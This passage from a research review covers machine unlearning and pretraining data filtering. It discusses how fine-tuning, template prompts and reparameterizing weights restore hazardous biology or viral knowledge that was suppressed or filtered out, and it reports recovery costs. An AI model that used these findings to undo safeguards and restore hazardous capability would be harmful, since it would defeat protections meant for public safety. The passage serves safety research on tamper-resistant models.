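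BLUR varied topic without holding sentence form or the number of training steps constant. The TOFU experiment compared the effects of form and topic over the same number of steps, so it is stronger evidence, at least for short questions with standard answers. It is still unclear whether form matters as much for knowledge spread over thousands of research papers. Even so, the finding is a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They can reject training data about viruses, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless data in a similar form is much harder to detect, and that rejecting it would annoy ordinary customers.

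### Suppression over intact knowledge

The form of a question matters because gradient ascent suppresses the phrasing of an answer more than the fact it contains. Yoon and colleagues divided each TOFU answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and a keyword, the name. As gradient ascent went on, the loss rose much more on the templates than on the names. The questions and answers in the forget set repeat the same phrasing, so each step suppresses that phrasing again, while only a small share of the training acts on any one name. When the researchers supplied the template, the unlearned model completed it with the removed name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar questions teaches the model to produce the template again, which leads it to produce the name as well.

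This agrees with the toy experiment, where restoring "Anthony" was enough to restore "Mark". It also fits Roger's suggestion that fine-tuning makes a model "try" to answer again. In all three accounts, unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact but leaves the fact in the weights.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for evidence of this inside the models. They worked mainly with Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open-weight models, and used scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems as the material to forget. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares a layer before and after unlearning. The researchers run the same inputs through both versions of the layer. For each version they build a matrix $K$ that records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then compute

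$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_{\text{before}} K_{\text{after}})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_{\text{before}}^2)\,\operatorname{Tr}(K_{\text{after}}^2)}},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A value of 1 means that the layer still sorts the inputs in the same way, and a value near 0 means that the old organisation is gone. After a single round of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, although accuracy on the forget set had fallen. Fine-tuning then brought most of that accuracy back.

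Their explanation is that accuracy depends heavily on the last layers. A small change there can move a lot of probability from one token to another while the earlier layers work as before. Larger changes across many layers compound and break down the model's internal organisation.

However, CKA is a coarse measure of how a layer organises a whole batch of text, so a model could lose a single fact without much change in CKA. If knowledge returns after fine-tuning on text that does not contain the test answers, that is better evidence that it was only suppressed. Many of the fine-tuning runs in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* used the forget set itself, so those runs alone cannot show whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it again.

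One experiment does compare different texts. Xu and colleagues put Yi-6B through 100 rounds of gradient ascent, each on a new piece of the forget set, until its accuracy on the forget set dropped from 78.9% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on varying amounts of three kinds of text, measured as a share of the size of the forget set:

| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
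| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text also restored most of it, but took much longer. Compressing the unlearned model's weights to four bits, which has undone unlearning in other work, restored none of it. The recovery from unrelated text may not show that the unlearned knowledge came back, because 100 rounds of gradient ascent had broken the whole model. Once repaired, a model can do fairly well on ordinary abstracts and code that it has never read.

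### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues call unlearning catastrophic if the model also loses what it was meant to keep, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set. Developers want unlearning that is neither, but with gradient ascent, Xu and colleagues got unlearning that was catastrophic, reversible, or both.

Whether fine-tuning brought the knowledge back depended on the learning rate used for unlearning. After 100 rounds of unlearning at a moderate rate, Yi-6B scored 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on the forget set then raised those scores to 80.0% and 65.0%, about where they had started. Unlearning at six times that rate made the forgetting irreversible, but it also made the model useless. Both scores fell to almost nothing and were still only 2.1% and 1.8% after the same fine-tuning.

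Accuracy alone could not have predicted which model would recover, but the distance the activations had moved from their original position was a much better predictor. In the model that recovered, the average distance was about 12 after unlearning and 1.4 after fine-tuning. In the ruined model, it was 133 and then 105. A developer could use such a measure to spot shallow unlearning before release, though Xu and colleagues could not define a precise threshold because it varies with the model, method and task.

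They found that one method came close to the ideal. It combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material. After 50 rounds, Yi-6B's accuracy was 27.8% on the forget set and had fallen from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, whose forget-set accuracy rose by about five and seven percentage points, respectively.

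Xu and colleagues rightly call this forgetting "seemingly" irreversible. They fine-tuned these models on unrelated text or part of the retain set, which were also the slowest ways to restore Yi-6B in the earlier experiment. An attacker who holds the weights can choose text that restores the knowledge faster. The 14-point loss on the retain set is also large for a model that people are supposed to use.

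### Methods meant to resist relearning

If unlearning acts mostly on repeated phrasing, one remedy is to vary it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU name questions in many different forms before unlearning, a method they call syntactic diversification. Blocking one template then no longer satisfies the forget loss. Loss rose about equally on templates and names, and after 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on similar questions for up to 47 steps recovered no names. Supplying the template no longer helped either. The model completed it with the right name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never after that.

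The method also did less damage, because the model forgot in fewer steps. The model's average score on the retain set, combining three measures of answer quality, was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. The method is inexpensive, since a small open-weight model wrote rephrasings that worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. But the method's developers ran these tests themselves, on a few made-up facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Hazardous knowledge also can't be reduced to a short list of questions to rephrase.

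Xu and colleagues independently tested RMU and three methods from 2025 (UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU) on Yi-6B at three learning rates, then fine-tuned each model. UnDIAL trains the model to imitate its own outputs with the scores of unwanted tokens lowered. AltPO rewards alternative answers and penalises the original ones, and PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints. At the middle learning rate, the three 2025 methods lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 14.7% and 27.4%. Fine-tuning returned it to between 72.1% and 79.1%.

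PDU and RMU held up better at the highest learning rate. PDU cut accuracy on the forget set to 1.6%, and fine-tuning restored it only to 41.2%. With RMU, it rose from 2.3% to 45.5%. Both methods had also nearly destroyed the model's performance on the retain set, but fine-tuning brought that back to about 55%, not far below the original 65.5%. So strong unlearning followed by repair can leave a lasting gap between accuracy on the forget set and on the retain set, although more than half of the original accuracy on the forget set still came back.

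Xiao and colleagues' method did much better in the split-facts test described earlier, but that result also comes from the method's own designers.

A more drastic remedy is to discard the old weights and train a new network. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, a network that started from random weights and only copied another model's outputs was slow to learn Korean. A new network could copy an unlearned model's outputs in the same way, without inheriting the knowledge stored in that model's weights. However, the developer would have to pay to train another network, and Lee and colleagues' language models were very small.

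## Does a model that never saw the material resist relearning it?

A model trained on filtered data resists relearning better than a model that has undergone unlearning, but it still relearns. Fine-tuning on harmless text often restores knowledge after unlearning, but in the largest experiment on language models it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the filtered subject. Fine-tuning on the subject itself did raise their scores, though they stayed below those of a model trained on the full data. A paper from October 2026 disputes how much of that gap came from the filtering and argues that missing information alone can never guarantee slow relearning.

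### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* is an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training data.

The filter's first stage is a keyword list. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in general text from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then checked in a second pass that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data.

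The second stage is a classifier, a small model that classifies text by its content and not just its vocabulary. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Many were biology papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web does not always appear in scientific papers.

Training used 500 billion tokens of web pages in the first phase, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional text in the second. The "strong filter" used only the keyword list. It removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the first phase (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" was identical in the first phase, but in the second it removed only documents that both the keyword list and the classifier flagged (4.96%). To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models trained on some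 of the remaining text more than once.

Much of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics". In tests on labelled documents, the filter caught 98% of the relevant ones, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. A much milder version, which removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be relevant, took out 0.94% of the first-phase documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and were surprised by how little this harmed the models. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

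### Scores before fine-tuning

The filters lowered scores on the biology questions and left general ability almost unchanged:

| Test | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, robust set | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, no visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
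| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each of the first four rows. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about the same, so they seem to have learned almost none of what the test measures. On the robust set, which leaves out questions that models can answer from the options alone, they scored nine or ten points above guessing. They may have learned some relevant general biology, or the remaining questions may still contain hints.

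These scores alone give a developer little reason to choose filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the baseline. This post-training method trains a model so that its activations on harmful text (the forget set) point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden. Circuit breaking also works on a finished model, without repeating the pretraining. The two methods differed substantially only under fine-tuning.

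### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The researchers fine-tuned each model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for more than 10,000 steps. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, although the articles had nothing to do with hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions did not change.

The clearest advantage of filtering is that someone who downloads a filtered model and adapts it to an ordinary task is unlikely to give it hazardous knowledge by accident. This can happen with an unlearned model because benign relearning brings back facts that are still in the weights, and a filtered model never learned those facts.

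### Fine-tuning on related text

An attacker would use text on the missing subject, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. They ran this four times for each model, adjusting all the weights in two runs and a small number of added weights (LoRA) in the other two.

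This was a demanding test, because the WMDP writers had drawn their questions from these same papers. The revised version of the study compared the papers with the sort of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 second-phase documents that the classifier had scored highest. With 150 million tokens of training in each case, the papers raised WMDP scores noticeably more than these documents did, especially when the options were hidden. How fast a model relearns therefore depends on the quality of the text as well as the amount. The researchers expect that an attacker with everything the filter had removed, not just the highest-scoring part, would do better than they did.

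The study plots its results as curves, without numerical final scores. All the models improved during fine-tuning. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models improved more slowly, and in a post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues describe them as "still noticeably worse" than the baseline at the end of fine-tuning.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the same experiment less favourably. They report that recovering the performance lost through filtering took up to 10,000 steps and cost less than $100. The two descriptions can both be right because fine-tuning also improved the baseline, so a filtered model could reach the baseline's original score and still trail the fine-tuned baseline. The original score is the more useful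 comparison for judging misuse, because a filtered model that reaches it has lost the protection filtering gave it.

The post defines tamper resistance as staying below the baseline after fine-tuning, and says not to expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. The University of Oxford (2025) made a stronger claim when it publicized the study, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", but the model's scores on the stand-in questions rose as soon as it had papers to learn from.

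Better evidence supports the claim that filtering resists more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards. Other safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, while the filtered models were still behind after 10,000. Tampering directly with a filtered model's activations was unexpectedly effective at raising its multiple-choice scores, but its scores did not rise when the answer options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the model had become better at exploiting the options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

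O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, though they did not test how the effort of collecting it affects relearning. Their models were also modest in size and were not trained as chat assistants, and a better attack may exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

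### Teaching false facts

If ignorance slows relearning, false beliefs might slow it further, since a model would have to unlearn the error before learning the fact. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a larger scale by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology forget set in two ways and mixing the results into the second phase of training.

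The first rewrite was meant to fool a non-expert. It replaced advanced terms, names and numbers with plausible wrong ones and left common knowledge alone. The second was meant to be close to nonsense. It kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the paper's content with school-level cell biology. In one example, a bacterium became a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. During fine-tuning, models trained on the false documents learned the multiple-choice answers slightly more slowly. On the other measures, scores rose more often than they fell, perhaps because the documents made the models better at guessing. The researchers also suspect that the documents helped little because Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims did not form a coherent picture that a model could believe. A more carefully designed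 set might work better.

### Facts and habits

Filtering seems to help only with some kinds of unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. One model had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, but it resisted the fine-tuning only slightly more than the unfiltered model.

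One hypothesis is that a model's resistance to relearning filtered material depends on whether that material is knowledge or a habit. A technical fact is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can leave a model without it. Being rude or complying with a bad request requires no particular fact, and a model can learn to do either from a few examples. The hypothesis fits two sets of experiments, but the models in the second set were small.

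*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews evidence that filtering has produced more durable safeguards when it covered a whole field of science or engineering than when it covered a niche topic. One likely reason is that a model trained on everything around a niche topic already has most of what it needs to learn that topic. It is also unclear how well filtering can work where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders study the same flaws.

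### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

The usual explanation for these results is that unlearning leaves the information in the weights, while filtering keeps it out, so a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even if a developer could prove that a model's weights contain no information about some material, this would not prove that relearning it must take many steps.

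They measure information as mutual information, the same quantity Deeb and Roger used to define successful removal. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a label $Y$ is +1 or −1, so its uncertainty is one bit. If looking at the weights reveals the label, the mutual information between label and weights is one bit. If both labels are still equally likely afterwards, it is zero.

The measure does not depend on how strong the trace is. A weight that is 0.001 for one label and −0.001 for the other identifies the label as surely as one that is 1,000 or −1,000. It also does not measure how the weights will change under further training.

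### An example with one parameter

Rosati and colleagues illustrate the gap between information and speed with a model that has a single weight $\theta$ and always predicts that number. Its loss on a label $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. Each training step moves the weight part of the way towards the current label:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(y - \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weight starts at 0. Training lasts ten steps, and nine of them use harmless examples whose label is always 0. The remaining step uses the sensitive label $Y$.

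Suppose $Y$ is +1 and the step size is 0.5, so each step covers half the distance. If the sensitive example comes last, the nine harmless steps leave the weight at 0 and the last step moves it to 0.5. If it comes first, the weight rises to 0.5 and then halves nine times, ending at about 0.001. If a filter replaces the sensitive example with another harmless one, the weight stays at exactly 0.

An attacker now fine-tunes the model on the sensitive label with a step size of 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so the loss shrinks to 81% of its previous value. Let $\ell_0$ be the loss at the start, $\epsilon$ the target loss and $\gamma$ the attacker's step size. The number of steps is

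$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\ell_0/\epsilon)}{-2\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With the label seen last, the loss starts at $\frac{1}{2}(1-0.5)^2 = 0.125$. To reach a target of 0.01, the attacker needs $\ln(12.5)/0.211$, or just under 12 steps. The other cases follow in the same way:

| When training used the sensitive label | Final weight | Information about the label | Steps to relearn it |
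|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 12 |
| Second to last | 0.25 | 1 bit | 16 |
| First | 0.001 | 1 bit | 19 |
| Never | 0 | 0 bits | 19 |

The first three models contain exactly the same information, since the sign of the weight gives the label away, yet relearning takes between 12 and 19 steps. The model that saw the label first and the one that never saw it both need 19 steps, though only one of them stores the label. So the amount of information does not determine the time to relearn, and a slow recovery does not prove that the information was absent. (The result assumes weights of unlimited precision. If rounding turned 0.001 into 0, the stored label would be gone.)

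The order of training also mattered in a small language model, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters). Rosati and colleagues trained it on a fixed amount of news classification, placed at different points in a longer run of ordinary text. The closer the news classification was to the end of the run, the less fine-tuning the model needed to recover the skill, and the amount needed fell sharply near the end. The effect was smaller for a second task, text generation. The researchers did not measure how much information the weights held in these experiments.

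### Learning from nothing in one step

In the one-parameter example, a model that never saw the label is at least as slow to learn it as any other model. But in another example from Rosati and colleagues, such a model learns the task in one step. The input $X$ is either +1 or −1, the correct label always equals the input, and the model predicts $aX$. With $a = 0$, the prediction is always 0, so it contains no information about the label. If the filter has removed all the examples of this task, the weights contain no information about those examples either. Yet one fine-tuning step with a step size of 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct.

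The model could learn so fast because its input already had the right form and only the multiplier was missing. Similarly, a filtered language model was trained on general material about cells, proteins and laboratory work, which might prepare it to learn the missing papers quickly.

In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into categories, then made it unlearn the difference between world news and business news. Relearning took 252 updates on average. A copy with the same general pretraining, which had never been trained to sort news, needed only 75. A network with random weights had not learned the distinction after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the copy was also much worse at the categories that the unlearned model had kept. Still, never having been trained on the task did not make the copy slow to learn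 it, because general pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed.

Both cases involve a rule or skill that a model can learn from a few examples. But much of what WMDP tests consists of separate facts, and a model cannot infer from general knowledge which of several plausible findings a particular paper reported, so it has to read the paper. The one-step example therefore shows that a model that never saw the material is not guaranteed to resist relearning it, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a filtered model relearns biology.

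### The same model with different parameters

The argument most relevant to *Deep Ignorance* is that models with different weights can produce identical outputs and still respond differently to training. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a model predicts $abX$, the product of two weights and the input. Every prediction is 0 if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, or if both weights are 0. With the same training, the first version learns the correct rule in a single step, while the second never learns it, because changing either of its weights alone has no effect on the output.

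Any guarantee based only on information must give both models the same minimum relearning time, because they contain the same information. That minimum can be no longer than the time the faster model takes. If an attacker can easily convert a released model into an equivalent that relearns faster, the released model's slower relearning offers little protection.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered baseline that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They rewrote the parameters without changing the models' outputs, which required no data or further training. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and kept 100 others for testing. Each run lasted 293 updates and was repeated three times with the questions in a different order.

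| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | Rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With both models in their released form, the filtered model lagged behind the baseline, as in the original study. After the filtered model was rewritten, it matched the baseline on the training questions. When the baseline was rewritten in a way that slowed it down, it looked more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had full knowledge of the subject.

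### How far the retest reaches

The filtered model's disadvantage disappeared only on questions it had trained on. On the held-out questions, rewriting cut the gap from about 15 percentage points to 6. The held-out score is the better measure of whether a model has regained knowledge of a subject, because training accuracy also rises when a model memorises the answers. With only 100 held-out questions, the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of the filter.

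The retest used the full WMDP biology set instead of the robust one, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing.

The retest was also much shorter than the original test. It used 293 updates on about 1,200 short questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers. Nobody has shown that rewriting the parameters would close the gap over a run as long as the original. The effect also depends on the training algorithm. The retest used the simplest form of gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues note that other algorithms need their own analysis.

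The retest made the filtered model relearn faster and the unfiltered one relearn more slowly. The most important missing result is a faster unfiltered model, because an attacker would choose the fastest available version of either. If the fastest unfiltered model still relearns faster than the fastest filtered one, filtering has a real effect that the original comparison measured imperfectly. The slowed unfiltered model is a useful warning about such comparisons, but it would not make a good safeguard, because an attacker could reverse the rewriting as easily as a developer applied it.

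Rosati and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they have shown. In their introduction, they call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Later they limit the finding to their own runs and training budget, and say that the theory limits what can be guaranteed, not how useful filtering is. The evidence supports the later statements. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026, though when they released the models they invited others to look for cases where filtering provides less resistance.

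The dispute is about how fast a model learns when an attacker already has the relevant text. It doesn't affect the result with Wikipedia articles, because rewriting the parameters adds no facts to a model. An attacker still has to find the missing material, or another way for the filtered model to work it out.

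## Do larger models and stronger filters make relearning harder?

Stronger filters make relearning harder, and so does training a model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. The effect of size is less clear. Compared with unfiltered models of the same size, filtering sets large models back more than small ones, but large models also learn more from each token of fine-tuning text. Recovery has been cheap so far. In a study of protein models with up to three billion parameters, the most expensive recovery took at most $79 of computing.

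### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content token by token, so they needed a label for every token. They ran a sample of text through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into thousands of separate features. About 600 of the features responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to imitate the labels.

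About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical word. In the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, about half the tokens weren't medical. Filtering out whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text behind.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each kind of filter and compared them by compute slowdown. They took a filtered model's loss on medical text, worked out how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, and compared the two amounts:

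$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes tested, and it is safer to read it as "thousands".

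The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved less with size than unfiltered models did. On two tests based on medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

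Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to training from scratch, mostly on text about other subjects, so it doesn't measure how much more work an attacker has to do. An attacker starts with a model already trained on English and a good deal of biology, and trains it only on medical text. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers from PubMed, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered baseline's loss. The loss-masking model needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model 1.5 times as many. Token removal's slowdown was more than 200 times that of document filtering, but undoing it took only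 about nine times as much fine-tuning.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out medical text and also uses some of it to push the model away from the subject. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi remove the highest-ranked documents, which contain 20% of all tokens. The most medical of these, containing 5% of all tokens, become the forget set. The model trains normally on the remaining text, but after every 50 steps it takes one gradient ascent step on the forget set, at three to five times the normal learning rate. This adds about 2% to the computation.

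Training algorithms keep running averages of recent gradients and use them to choose the next step. Glarou and Jaggi keep one set of averages for normal steps and another for suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one set, the model's knowledge of biology suffered far more, and the model became no harder to fine-tune.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted how many million tokens it took to reach the loss of a model trained on the full data. "Filter and RMU" means they applied RMU to the document-filtered model after pretraining.

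| Parameters | Document filter | Filter and RMU | Token filter | Filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. This advantage appears to depend on when suppression is applied. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using documents from the same forget set, it needed at most 6% more fine-tuning than the filtered model. When they used the same objective during pretraining, it needed more than 13 times as much as the filtered model. They don't know why, and leave open whether suppression removes leftover medical knowledge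 or arranges the network in a way that makes medicine slow to learn.

Suppression weakened other abilities only modestly. At 1.03 billion parameters, it barely changed the loss on general web text. With suppression, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher after document filtering alone.

The table also shows a smaller advantage for token filtering than Rathi and Radford found. At about one billion parameters, token filtering took only about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, compared with nine times as much in their experiment. The two experiments differ in model size, classifier, amount of text removed and training algorithm, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

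Glarou and Jaggi point out that even the best result in the table, 2.09 million tokens, is small in absolute terms. It is about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, or roughly 50 steps of fine-tuning. Suppression's lead also depends on the measure. When they continued fine-tuning the largest suppression model to 16 million tokens, it still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but about as well as the token-filtered one. They pretrained each model only once, and the only attack they tested was fine-tuning on PubMed.

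### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Of these experiments, only the study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues includes a cost estimate for full recovery. Proteins are chains of amino acids. Researchers train a protein language model to predict amino acids they have hidden in these chains, and the model learns patterns that help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights of such models, and some already leave viruses out of the training data as a safeguard.

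Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%.

As in the experiments on medicine, filtering did more damage to larger models. Each model ranked mutations by their effect, and its score was the rank correlation with laboratory measurements (1 would be a perfect ranking). Between the smallest model and the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with the narrower filter. For other proteins, it rose by almost exactly the same amount with or without the filter.

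Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld. Restoring the three-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because they tested this model, the largest, at only four points during fine-tuning. Restoring average performance on viral mutations took less than a third of the computation at the upper end of that range. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

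These prices exclude the work of finding the right sequences. That is reasonable for proteins, since most of the data is public, but data could be the expensive part for other hazardous knowledge.

Fine-tuning on permitted data also recovered some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher, so the filter still had an effect. But predicting the effects of mutations is partly a general skill, which a model can carry over from other proteins to viral ones. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they fine-tuned filtered language models on Wikipedia articles, perhaps because their tests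 depended more on particular facts and the articles had little to do with biology.

### Why the token counts differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model caught up with the baseline after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 305 million. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that one filter lasted at least 3,000 times as long as the other.

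O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both the filtered model and the baseline on 305 million tokens, and the baseline kept improving too. Glarou and Jaggi stopped as soon as the filtered model reached the loss the baseline had before any fine-tuning, which is a much easier target.

Their target was also a loss on journal articles, and their largest filtered model started close to it. Before fine-tuning, its loss was only 0.21 above the baseline's, which means that it gave the correct next tokens about a fifth less probability on average. Both models had trained on web pages. A model learns how PubMed papers are written from a few batches of them, and that alone lowers the loss. Glarou and Jaggi's own results show that a model can catch up on PubMed text without getting any better at answering medical questions. When their 521-million-parameter filtered model matched the baseline's PubMed loss,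 its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.54 above the baseline's, up from 1.37 above before fine-tuning.

A third experiment supports this explanation. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, some of them without the biology articles. They measured the loss on other Wikipedia articles about biology, so a filtered model had little to gain from learning a new style. The filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the baseline, so an attacker would have to put back more than half of the roughly 137 million tokens the filter removed. With a broader filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model needed 92 million tokens. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

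| Removed subject | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Point of comparison | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | Baseline's original loss on journal articles | 0.10 million |
| Biology | 254 million | 3.7 billion | Baseline's original loss on Wikipedia articles | 85 million |
| Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Test scores of an equally fine-tuned baseline | 305 million, still behind |
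| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 315 billion | Baseline's original loss on viral proteins | about 800 million to 1.3 billion |

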